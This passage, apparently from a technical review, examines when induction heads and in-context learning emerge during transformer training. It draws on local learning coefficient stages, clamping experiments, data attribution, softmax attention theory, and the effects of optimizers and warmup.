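If $\gamma$ is negligible, a direction with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$ raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ for any $k$, so it contributes exactly 1/2, the correct value. For the language model, $n\beta$ was $100/\ln 100$, or about 21.7, and the researchers ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint.

The definition applies only at a local minimum, and weights in the middle of training are rarely at one. The loss can still fall in some direction, so the sampler may move toward weights with lower loss and produce a meaningless or even negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull toward the starting weights, but they consider it an open problem why the method works away from a local minimum. The curve is therefore better evidence of when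 something changed than of how complex the model was at that moment.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve leveled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Stage | Updates | Main change | Evidence |
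|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | Predictions come within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the text's two-token frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Loss on these sequences improves relative to other text, and removing position information starts to hurt |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
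| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | Prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads, and the in-context learning score improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No major change found | – |

In this run, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, the reverse of the order in the theorem. Previous-token attention started to rise about 2,000 updates earlier and continued to rise through LM4, so the two events overlapped.

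The boundaries are partly subjective because they depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the slope that counts as level. Hoogland and colleagues measured that slope against the logarithm of time. They also chose the other measures after they had the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. The definition of one of these measures is also inconsistent. Their appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after it, which taken literally would pick out heads that detect duplicates. But the in-context learning score doesn't depend on this definition, and it improved in the same stage.

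LM1 to LM4 appeared again in four more runs with different seeds, and LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. The comparison between runs covers only the loss and LLC curves, so it is good evidence that the stages recur but weaker evidence that the heads always form in the same order.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression in the prompt. During the first 1,000 updates, it learned to ignore the context and predict zero, the best guess when the hidden vector averages zero. The solvable models of linear attention lack this stage because they start with tiny weights and so already predict almost zero. The regression transformer's in-context learning improved from update 1,000 to about update 40,000. Between updates 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell sharply.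 All five seeds went through the same stages with little variation.

### Following individual heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to individual heads of the same language model. The sampler changes one head's weights at a time while the rest stay fixed, which gives a separate LLC curve for each of the 16 heads.

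The curves started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers grouped them by shape alone, the groups matched the heads' functions. Two heads were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, two were induction heads, and the other 11 mostly memorized common token sequences. The induction heads ended with low values, which fits the idea that copying is a simple rule, while heads that had memorized more sequences ended with higher values. The two induction heads also began to contribute to in-context learning at different times, so even a single model has no exact date when induction heads emerge.

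At update 8,500, the boundary between LM3 and LM4, the heads that ended training as previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple memorized sequences. The first-layer heads were therefore useful before there was an induction circuit.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later studied the same model using susceptibilities, which measure how slightly disturbing one head's weights affects predictions of particular tokens relative to the overall loss. Susceptibilities for repeated pairs, such as "the cat ... the cat", were small until about update 2,000. They then grew slowly, and the growth sped up shortly before update 10,000. In a two-dimensional map of the susceptibilities, the repeated pairs had not separated from other tokens at update 9,000 but clearly had by update 17,500. Three other seeds gave similar overall results, although the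 heads' roles differed between seeds.

The same paper refers to an earlier measurement of K-composition, the extent to which an induction head's keys depend on the output of a previous-token head. K-composition also rose gradually from about update 2,000, and its slope changed near update 8,500. The connection between the heads therefore started to form thousands of updates before either head's attention pattern changed much.

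### What the LLC can and cannot explain

The LLC can show that something changed even if researchers don't yet know what to look for. A prefix-matching score can only show when induction heads form, whereas the LLC also detected the earlier stages, in which the model learned common sequences.

Its link to a theory of timing is much looser. For Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible weights by how well they fit the data, there is an approximate formula for how a region of weights ranks after $n$ samples. The best region has the lowest value of

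$$n\,L + \mathrm{LLC}\cdot\ln n.$$

A simple solution is favored at first. A more complex one with lower loss replaces it once the decrease in the first term exceeds the increase in the second. If the complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the LLC by 10, the switch happens at about 9,100 samples, where $0.01n = 10\ln n$.

Hoogland and colleagues use this formula only as motivation. It is unclear how far it applies to training by gradient descent, and using it as a forecast would require the loss and LLC of a solution that training has not yet reached. The switches it describes also don't resemble LM3, where the LLC fell. They point out that the theory of successive saddle points doesn't account for such simplifying stages either. So the LLC can be used to date a stage after the model has passed through it, but not to derive when the stage should occur. This leaves open whether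 early changes in the LLC could serve as a warning.

### Weights and attention patterns give different orders

Previous-token heads form first in this text model, although the theorem predicts that they form last. In small transformers trained on artificial recall tasks, both parts of the circuit usually appear together. Zucchet and colleagues saw both attention patterns form in a single transition. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next emerged together as the loss dropped, around update 200.

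Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found the same thing on a task that copying can't solve. Their model had to infer from four examples which of three labeling rules applied. Accuracy rose in three steps, to about 35%, 75% and 100%. Two changes both appeared at the start of the last step: the first layer began to combine each item with its label, and the second layer began to attend to the results.

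Much of the apparent conflict arises because the theorem describes when weights form, while Hoogland and colleagues measure when attention patterns form. An induction head can have the right weights and still attend to the wrong places, because its keys depend on the first layer. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) report something similar about their transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Even when the second layer is mostly in its final state, its attention can look very different from its final pattern if the first layer is still changing.

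The equations of Muşat and colleagues show how large this effect is. In their model $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ affect the loss only through the correct label's attention score, $y = \theta_2 a$, where

$$a = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+2N-2}$$

is that label's attention to the item just before it. Under gradient flow, the two parameters then grow in a fixed relation to each other:

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{d\theta_2} = \theta_2(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_1 + \frac{e^{\theta_1}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\theta_2^2}{2}.$$

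With $N = 100$, a run passes through these values:

| Matching weight $\theta_2$ | Previous-token weight $\theta_1$ | Previous-token attention | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 3.5 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In this run, the order depends on whether one measures the weights or the attention. In the weights, matching passes 1/2 before previous-token attention does. But when the previous-token attention pattern is half complete, the query still gives the correct label only 3% of its attention. Someone who scored the heads as Hoogland and colleagues did would therefore report that the previous-token head came first.

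The early rise in K-composition fits this account, since it suggests that the weights for matching began to align before previous-token attention was strong. However, K-composition also depends on the first-layer head's output, so it does not measure $\theta_2$ alone.

### Why the gap is longer in text

The choice of measure can explain the order in the text model, but not the length of the gap. In the equations above, the time from previous-token attention reaching 0.1 to attention on the correct label reaching 0.5 is at most about 1% of the total wait. At ordinary checkpoint intervals, the two patterns would seem to form together, as they do in the recall transformers. In the text model, previous-token attention began to rise at update 6,500 and induction heads began to form at update 8,500, a gap of almost a quarter of the training up to that point.

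The task probably explains the rest. In the random sequences of Muşat and colleagues, only an induction head can use information about the previous token. In ordinary text, that information also helps predict common three-token sequences. Hoogland and colleagues saw some first-layer heads begin to attend more to the previous token during LM2, the stage in which the model learned such sequences. At update 8,500, the future circuit heads were also predicting memorized sequences. These findings suggest that previous-token heads first form in training on text because they help predict common sequences, and that the induction circuit then uses them. This isn't proven, since no one removed that other use to see whether the gap disappeared.

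If this is right, the solvable models leave out the possibility that a circuit starts with a working previous-token head, which could make in-context learning emerge sooner. Such a circuit needs to learn only the matching and output weights, so $a$ is close to 1 instead of $1/(2N)$. In the theory, this removes one of the two sources of dilution that produce the $N^2$ law.

Evidence from larger models doesn't yet show whether previous-token heads or induction heads form first. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters through ten checkpoints each. Both types of head formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show the order. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMoE, one of the three models, comes after 20 billion tokens.

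Xu also found that the heads in the circuit change during training. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Hoogland and colleagues traced only the heads that ended up in the circuit, so they could have missed a head that did the same job earlier and then changed roles. A stronger test would score every head at closely spaced checkpoints. This is feasible for small models, since *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and saved it every 100 updates for the first 20,000.

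### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

The order in which the parts form doesn't show which part delays the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested which part does by clamping, which means fixing part of the model's computation throughout training as if the model had already learned it.

The experiments used a two-layer, attention-only transformer and sequences with two labeled images and a query image. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to copy the right one from the context. Accuracy stayed at about 50% while the model picked one of the two labels at random, then rose to nearly 100%. The clamping experiments kept only one second-layer head and compared the resulting loss curves.

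| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau and a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | A drop of similar shape |
| Previous-token attention and the copying of what it finds | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
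| First layer and copying of the label | A mostly smooth decline |
| All of matching, including the first layer | A smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting parts produce the sudden drop. The first layer must find the previous token and pass it on, the second layer must match it, and the model must copy the chosen label to its output. These parts correspond closely to $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$.

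The experiment resembles the earlier example of a product of small weights, where the wait gets much shorter with each weight that no longer has to grow. Singh and colleagues proved that a version with three vectors has a saddle point. Their clamped transformers follow the same pattern, although the speedup is much smaller.

Two results fit the solvable models less well. Supplying the previous-token attention pattern alone made little difference, and the first layer must also learn to output the information it retrieves in a form that the second layer can use. The simplified architecture of Muşat and colleagues makes this step unnecessary. A theory that equates the previous-token head with its attention pattern misses part of what the first layer has to learn.

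Copying was also harder than in the theory, where the output weight emerges long before the other two parameters. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, the drop came later, and they used further clamping to trace this delay to copying. Increasing the number of image classes also delayed the drop, but by slowing matching.

The difference probably comes from how the tasks represent labels. If labels are new random vectors, the model can copy all of them by learning one number, whereas a fixed set of labels allows it to learn each one separately. A language model's vocabulary is a very large fixed set, and Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads. Their contexts contained only two pairs, so their experiments provide little evidence about the dilution of attention that dominates the theory at large $N$.

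### When a simpler solution comes first

Which part of the circuit forms first may also depend on what the model has already learned. Edelman and colleagues studied this in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains much like those of Gibson and colleagues, but with only two or three states. The models first gave every state equal probability. Then, during a long plateau, they based their predictions on how often each state had appeared in the sequence, before abruptly switching to an induction circuit.

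To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues analyzed a model with only two trainable parts, a matrix for matching and a list of weights for how far back the first layer attends. Starting from uniform values, the first gradient step pushes the matching matrix in the right direction. With two states, the entries that match a state with itself grow about four times as fast as the others. The same step mostly increases the first layer's weight on the current token, but the circuit needs that layer to attend to the previous token. The weight on the previous token doesn't grow the most until the second step.

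Matching therefore comes before previous-token attention here too, as in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues. The evidence from full transformers was less clear, but they did show a side effect that the theory predicts. In the simplified model, the gradient favors looking back by any odd number of tokens, even though only looking back by one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the transformers' position weights shortly before the final drop in loss. This is stronger evidence for the theory's account of how the first layer learns from the second than a similar loss curve would be.

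The simpler solution may delay the circuit's formation. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains whose state frequencies gave no useful information. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. But changing the chains may also have strengthened the useful signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the simpler solution.

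Reddy's experiments suggest instead that a simpler solution can help the circuit form, since most runs failed to find the circuit when guessing among the labels in the context was no use. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which weights the simpler solution trains. Guessing among the labels builds up the output weight, which the induction circuit also needs. Counting state frequencies trains the first layer to attend to the current token, and training then has to undo that.

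In text, learning common three-token sequences could both help and hinder the induction circuit. It gives the model previous-token heads to reuse, but it also weakens the gradient toward the circuit by lowering the loss on some tokens that copying would otherwise help to predict. To test which effect is larger, researchers could train a model on text with its common three-token sequences scrambled but its repetitions intact. If reuse has the larger effect, induction heads should form later in the scrambled text, and the time between the formation of previous-token heads and induction heads should shrink.

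## Which assumptions of the solvable models fail in language model training?

The solvable models simplify both the data and the model. The table lists five of their assumptions, how language model training differs from each, and how the difference affects emergence.

| | Solvable models | Language model training | Effect on emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every sequence poses a new task | Text also rewards memorizing | Can delay in-context learning, prevent it or make it fade |
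| Patterns | Every sequence contains the pattern to learn | Some documents repeat far more than others | Changes the speed |
| Attention | Often no softmax | Softmax | Keeps the sudden drop but changes the formula for the wait |
| Depth | One or two layers and few other parts | Many layers, feedforward networks, normalization | Adds parts to the circuit, with no formula for the wait |
| Starting point | Tiny or zero weights | Ordinary random weights, or an earlier model's | Sets the length of the wait and can nearly remove it |

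### When memorizing also works

Most solvable models draw a new task for every sequence, such as a new hidden vector or new labels. Chan and colleagues trained a model on characters that usually kept the same labels across sequences, so the model could either memorize the labels or copy them from the context. Burstiness, meaning that a class appears several times in one sequence, favored in-context learning. Adding classes did too, because the model then saw each class less often.

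These experiments used classes that were all equally common. When Chan and colleagues made the frequencies Zipfian, one model could keep both abilities. This worked best when the frequency of the $k$th most common class was roughly proportional to $1/k$, which is close to the distribution of words in natural language. With 1,600 classes, for example, the ten most common would make up 37% of the items and the rarest 800 would make up 9%. A model can memorize the common classes but still needs the context for the rare ones.

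The fraction of tokens that copying helps predict affects when in-context learning emerges, because the gradient toward copying comes mainly from tokens the model can't yet predict from memory. If copying helps with a tenth of the tokens, that gradient is roughly a tenth as large as if it helped with all of them, and under gradient flow the copying circuit takes about ten times as long to form. The fraction also shrinks as the model memorizes more, so a circuit that grows too slowly may never form.

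Memorizing can also replace in-context learning after it has emerged. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on data where both strategies worked. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to memorizing, or in-weight learning, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets, and they found that a penalty on large weights may make in-context learning last longer. A solvable model in which memorizing is useless can't reproduce this switch.

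Language models don't show the same decline in the in-context learning score. In the runs of Olsson and colleagues, the score stayed nearly constant after the jump. One likely reason is that text keeps introducing names and phrases too rare to memorize. On a narrower task, however, a low score late in training could mean that the ability never emerged or that the model lost it.

### A fixed rule alongside the induction head

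A model can also improve its predictions of text by learning rules simpler than copying from the context, such as which short sequences are common. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives the training curve for a target that combines such a rule with an induction head. The input is a sequence of $S$ random numbers. One part of the output must follow a 4-gram rule, so called because it uses only the last three tokens, and equal the number two places before the last one. The other part must match the output of an induction head.

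They proved that training goes through four phases. The model learns most of the fixed rule almost at once, stays on a plateau, suddenly learns the induction part, and then converges. The plateau's length grows as

$$\frac{(1+\rho)^2\,S}{w^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight of the fixed rule relative to the induction part, $w$ sets how sharply the target induction head focuses on matching tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the starting size of the weights. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

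The model learns the fixed rule first because the rule depends on a single position weight, which starts changing immediately, whereas matching depends on a product of key and query weights that are both tiny. The induction part also accounts for much less of the initial loss.

However, the two rules don't compete in the theorem's model. Each has its own output and its own head in the second layer, so learning one doesn't change the gradient for the other. In a language model, by contrast, both rules affect the same next-token probabilities. Removing the fixed rule from the theorem's model while keeping the induction part the same size would leave the plateau just as long.

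The proof also trains the two layers one at a time, so the previous-token head is complete before matching starts to grow, which is close to the order Hoogland and colleagues found in text. Training the layers separately may also explain why the wait grows only in proportion to $S$, not $S^2$ as in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues. But the two results also differ in that this proof's target induction head spreads its attention over many tokens instead of selecting one.

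Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, training both layers together. The position weights grew first, and the loss left its plateau as the key and query weights grew. This supports the assumption that the two kinds of weights learn at different speeds. However, they tracked only the overall size of the weights, so the result is not direct evidence about induction heads. They also made 1,500 passes over a small dataset, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorize it.

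### Mixtures of related tasks

Text mixes many tasks that share some structure, while a typical solvable model has one kind of task. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed linear attention on a mixture of two regression tasks whose hidden vectors vary along partly overlapping sets of directions. The model learns the shared directions first because they occur in both tasks. Its value weight grows in the process, which helps it learn the remaining directions quickly.

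If the tasks share a fraction $\kappa$ of all the directions, the plateau is shorter than for a single task covering the same directions equally by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The factor is smallest at $\kappa \approx 0.17$, where the plateau is 17% shorter. The derivation uses an unproved assumption about how the shared and separate directions grow together. Kwon and colleagues also saw the loss drop sooner in a GPT-2 model trained on mixed tasks, so the direction of the effect seems to hold beyond linear attention. But the effect is small in the formula compared with the effects of batch size and context length.

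### The samples that build induction heads

Many toy tasks put the pattern to learn in every sequence. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured how unevenly real text supplies it. They estimated the influence of a training sample $z$ on one attention head as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

The function $f$ measures how well the head performs its task, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ approximates the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The gradients are with respect to that head's weights only. The score estimates how much $f$ would rise if the sample had more weight in training.

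In the smallest Pythia model, the top tenth of samples contributed up to half of the total influence on induction heads. Many of the highest-ranked samples were LaTeX, XML, code, database records or meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters.

To test whether these samples mattered, Chen, Luo and Pan retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form faster. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The runs eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, so the samples affected how fast the heads formed more than their final scores.

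This seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that more repetition doesn't make induction heads emerge earlier. But they varied how many passages contained any repeated pair, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan selected the samples that helped most, many of them extremely repetitive. The kind of repetition may therefore matter more than its presence. The studies also measured different things, so a head that started forming at the same update but strengthened faster would look accelerated in the Pythia experiments and have an unchanged onset in Aoyama and colleagues' fits.

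No small set of samples triggers the transition. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later periods worked about as well as those from the transition itself. Induction heads kept strengthening even when the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the samples, which would leave about 51 of Pythia's 1,024 sequences per batch. Under the batch-and-context law, a batch this small would need about three times as many updates, so the heads should strengthen more slowly.

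In-context learning scores rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. This is stronger evidence of a link than if the two had only appeared together, though the model could also learn other ways to use context from repetitive samples.

Chen, Luo and Pan then used a language model to extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generated new ones. Adding this artificial data raised the prefix-matching score at the end of the test period by 10–16% in all four Pythia models. Patterns taken from the smallest model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own did. A theory of when in-context learning emerges may therefore need to describe the kinds of repetition in the text, but perhaps not separately for each model size.

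### What survives the softmax

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) solves for how a single softmax attention layer with separate key, query, value and output matrices trains. The model learns several linear regression tasks at once from noisy examples. From small initial weights, its loss falls slowly at first, then drops suddenly as each task gets its own head, and finally converges. The sudden drop therefore occurs with softmax attention in theory as well as in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues.

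The equations also show how softmax changes the wait. Let $\omega$ be the strength with which a head matches the examples to the query, and let $\mu$ be its output weight. For one task with $D$ input dimensions and a signal strength of 1, the head's early growth is approximately

$$\frac{d\ln\omega}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \frac{d\ln\mu}{dt} = D\left(\omega - \frac{\phi\,\mu}{N}\right).$$

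Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $\phi$ increases with the noise in the labels. The last term comes from the softmax. Attention starts out nearly uniform, so the head outputs the average label, which contains no information about the query. A larger $\mu$ amplifies this useless average, which holds $\mu$ down to about $N\omega/\phi$. Substituting that value into the first equation gives

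$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \approx \frac{N}{\phi\sqrt{d_k}}\,\omega^2, \qquad T \approx \frac{\phi\sqrt{d_k}}{N\,\omega(0)}.$$

At time $0.9T$, $\omega$ has grown only tenfold from its tiny starting value, and almost all the improvement comes in a short period around $T$. Since $\omega(0)$ is the product of an initial key weight and an initial query weight, halving both quadruples the wait. This agrees with Rawal and DeWeese's law for four small factors, which here are the keys, queries, values and outputs.

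The effect of context length $N$ is less consistent across models. In this formula, doubling $N$ halves the wait, because averaging over more examples makes the useless output less noisy. The plateau formulas for linear attention don't contain $N$. The difference may come from the starting weights, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues chose to be positive in every head and aligned with the tasks.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*) instead trained softmax models from ordinary random weights. Each head's matrices soon reduced to the same two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$. The heads also split into groups with opposite signs, so their output weights summed to nearly zero and their useless averages canceled.

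This cancellation should remove the dependence on $N$ from the early growth. For two heads with values $(\omega, \mu)$ and $(-\omega, -\mu)$, the approximate loss derived by He and colleagues begins as

$$L \approx 1 + \sigma^2 - 4\,\omega\mu,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The number of examples $N$ enters only through products of four or more small weights. They give no formula for the onset, so this is an inference from their loss and not a tested prediction. But it suggests that even the direction of the context effect can depend on how the heads start.

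### Starting with a working circuit

The size of the initial weights affects the plateau, but for language models, what those weights already do may matter more. To study this, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 12-layer "donor" model with 127 million parameters, then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer and trained it on new English text.

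The comparison model started the second stage with random weights. After 10 million words of that stage, a donor trained on 100 million words of English had 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the comparison model. The advantage was 21% after 30 million words and about 1% after 300 million. It shrank as the comparison model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words.

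That period, which corresponds to roughly 21–42 million tokens, also provides a test of the batch-and-context law on a model outside its original fit. With $B = 8$ and $C = 2{,}048$, the law predicts an onset at about 39 million tokens, which is within the range.

To find out which weights were responsible for the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the donor into a randomly initialized model. They also gave parts of the donor new random weights. The table shows how much of the full donor's advantage remained after 30 million words.

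| Starting weights | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random, plus the donor's first layer | 14% |
| Random, plus the first layer and six random donor heads | 37% |
| Random, plus the first layer and the induction circuit's six heads | 79% |
| Random, plus a hand-built induction circuit | 102% |
| Full donor, with its first layer and circuit heads randomized | 6% |

The hand-built circuit used statistics measured on the donor but none of its weights, so the advantage doesn't require hidden knowledge of English. The circuit's induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. The model recovered induction heads in the same positions during training, so it did not keep the original ones unchanged.

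Earlier training doesn't always help. Models initialized from donors trained on only a million words ended up 24–51% worse than those started from random weights after 10 to 30 million words of further training, and the reason is unclear. Another donor learned an artificial language of matching brackets and formed no induction circuit. Starting from its weights gave a smaller early advantage, but induction heads emerged no sooner than from random weights.

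The experiments also cast some doubt on whether the initial weights determine which head learns a task. In the theorem of Chen, Sheen and colleagues, the head that starts with the largest output weight for a task still has the largest as training proceeds. But when Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialized layers three times, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. The runs used different embeddings, data orders and tokenizers, any of which could have changed where the induction heads formed.

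These results come from one model size with three seeds per setting, and the transplant included the entire first layer as well as the six heads, together 7.7% of the model's weights. They show that supplying the circuit can replace most of the early learning, but they don't show how the wait before in-context learning emerges changes with the strength of a partly formed circuit.

### Parts that the solvable models leave out

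The same study found that the circuit in a standard model needs the first layer's feedforward network as well as attention heads. The previous-token heads relied on a vector that this network added at every position. Removing the network's output lowered one head's previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.03 and an induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average restored both heads.

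Simplified models such as Reddy's skip this step. A model that has to build the necessary signal first might form induction heads later, but there is little evidence that it does. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, small models formed induction heads during a similar period of training with and without feedforward networks. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size from 2 to 24 layers.

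There is still no proof for deeper models. Chen, Sheen and colleagues study a single layer and leave additional layers, normalization and position encodings to future work. He and colleagues also study a single layer without normalization or position encodings. Wang, Yu and colleagues study two layers, but the layers don't learn at the same time. These analyses make a sudden drop plausible in a full transformer, but they don't provide a formula for when it would happen.

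### Which failures matter most

Failures that only rescale time are the easiest to correct. These probably include the concentration of useful repetition in certain documents, the mixture of related tasks, and the share of text where copying helps prediction. A test run could measure their combined effect if later runs used the same text. Replacing softmax and leaving out batch noise are more serious because they can change how the wait before in-context learning emerges depends on $N$ and $B$.

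Failed assumptions that change the order in which skills are learned are harder to correct, because converting between time scales cannot restore that order. For example, solvable models leave out the uses that previous-token heads have in text besides in-context learning.

The most serious failures remove the plateau before in-context learning emerges, or stop it from emerging at all. If a developer continues training a model that already has induction heads, most of the plateau that the theory describes may be missing. Memorization can also prevent in-context learning from emerging or replace it later, so a formula for the plateau's length may predict when in-context learning will emerge even though it never does or doesn't last.

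## How do the optimizer, warmup and learning rate move the onset?

Most solvable models assume gradient flow, but developers train language models with other optimizers and vary the learning rate. Varying the learning rate mainly stretches or compresses the time axis. Changing the optimizer can do more than rescale time, and in some models it removes the long plateaus.

### Optimizers and schedules

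Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that computes each gradient from a random batch. Researchers often add momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\overline{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + 10^{-8}}.$$

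If the gradient stays the same for a while, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ however small the gradient is. The constant prevents division by zero and has this value in the Pythia configuration of Biderman and colleagues.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. The gradient of a matrix combines several independent directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal before taking a step, so weak directions grow as fast as strong ones.

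Warmup usually raises the learning rate to its peak in a straight line. Decay then lowers it, often along half a cosine wave.

### The learning rate as a clock

In gradient flow, each update advances time by its learning rate, so the time elapsed is the sum of all the learning rates so far. With a linear warmup of $W$ updates to a peak rate $\eta$, the time after $T$ updates is

$$t = \begin{cases} \eta\,T^2/(2W) & \text{during warmup} \\ \eta\,(T - W/2) & \text{afterward, at a constant rate.} \end{cases}$$

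Suppose in-context learning emerges at $t = 2$ and the peak rate is 0.001. Without warmup, it emerges at update 2,000. A warmup of 1,000 updates delays it by 500 updates, half the length of the warmup. With a warmup of 10,000 updates, it emerges at about update 6,300, while the learning rate is still rising.

This conversion works only if the steps are small. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, analyze a quadratic loss, where one update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h = 0.1$, 90% of the error remains. If $\eta h = 1.9$, the update overshoots and leaves 90% with the opposite sign. Halving that learning rate would leave only 5%. A lower rate can therefore make faster progress in directions of high curvature, so warmup does more than delay training.

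They saw the same trade-off when training Llama-style language models. At high peak rates, a longer warmup could make the loss worse early in training but better later. Their best runs, on models with 60 to 350 million parameters, used 30,000 to 50,000 of 128,000 updates for warmup. They measured validation loss rather than induction heads, but the heads would probably form before such a long warmup ended.

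### Why small gradients don't stop Adam

Adam does more than change the clock, because it also changes how fast weights grow relative to each other. Take linear attention with separate keys and queries, where a head's three factors all have size $v$ and the wait under gradient flow is about $1/(\lambda^2 v(0))$. An idealized sign update keeps only the direction of the gradient and moves each factor by $\eta$ every time. With long contexts, the product $v^3$ has to reach $1/\lambda$, which takes

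$$T = \frac{\lambda^{-1/3} - v(0)}{\eta}$$

updates. The table compares the two for four heads that each start aligned with a different eigenvector. The gradient-flow waits are in time constants, and the sign-update waits are in updates at $\eta = 0.001$, so only the trends are comparable.

| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Gradient flow, $v(0)=0.01$ | Gradient flow, $v(0)=0.001$ | Sign update, $v(0)=0.01$ | Sign update, $v(0)=0.001$ |
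|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625 | 6,250 | 1,347 | 1,356 |
| 0.3 | 1,111 | 11,111 | 1,484 | 1,493 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 1,700 | 1,709 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2,144 | 2,153 |

Under gradient flow, the slowest direction takes 16 times as long to learn as the fastest. Under the sign update it takes 1.6 times as long, so the separate plateaus merge. The starting size largely determines the wait under gradient flow but hardly matters under the sign update.

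The loss still falls slowly at first, because the prediction depends on a product of three growing factors. For a single direction, the wait (the first 10% of the fall) takes about 37% of the total time, and the drop (the next 80%) takes about 51%. These proportions are close to those in the language models of Olsson and colleagues, and they don't depend on a well-chosen starting size. This only weakly supports the sign update, since a language model is much more complicated than one head with three equal factors.

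Adam only approximates a sign update. When batches are noisy, gradients partly cancel in its running average, so its steps are smaller than $\eta$. But near the saddle point, the noise in a head's gradient should shrink along with the useful part, because the head's other small factors multiply both. Adam's progress should then depend much more on how consistent the gradient is from batch to batch than on how small the weights are.

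### Learning all the heads at once

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath derive the same contrast for a simplified Muon, which has no momentum and makes the strengths exactly equal. They assume that the initial weights are tiny and that each head is aligned with a different eigenvector. Under these assumptions, all heads grow together at a constant rate, and each finishes after a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, as in the sign-update columns above. In simulations without the alignment assumption, the heads still learned together. With 20 heads and two input directions, gradient descent used only as many heads as necessary, while the simplified Muon used all of them.

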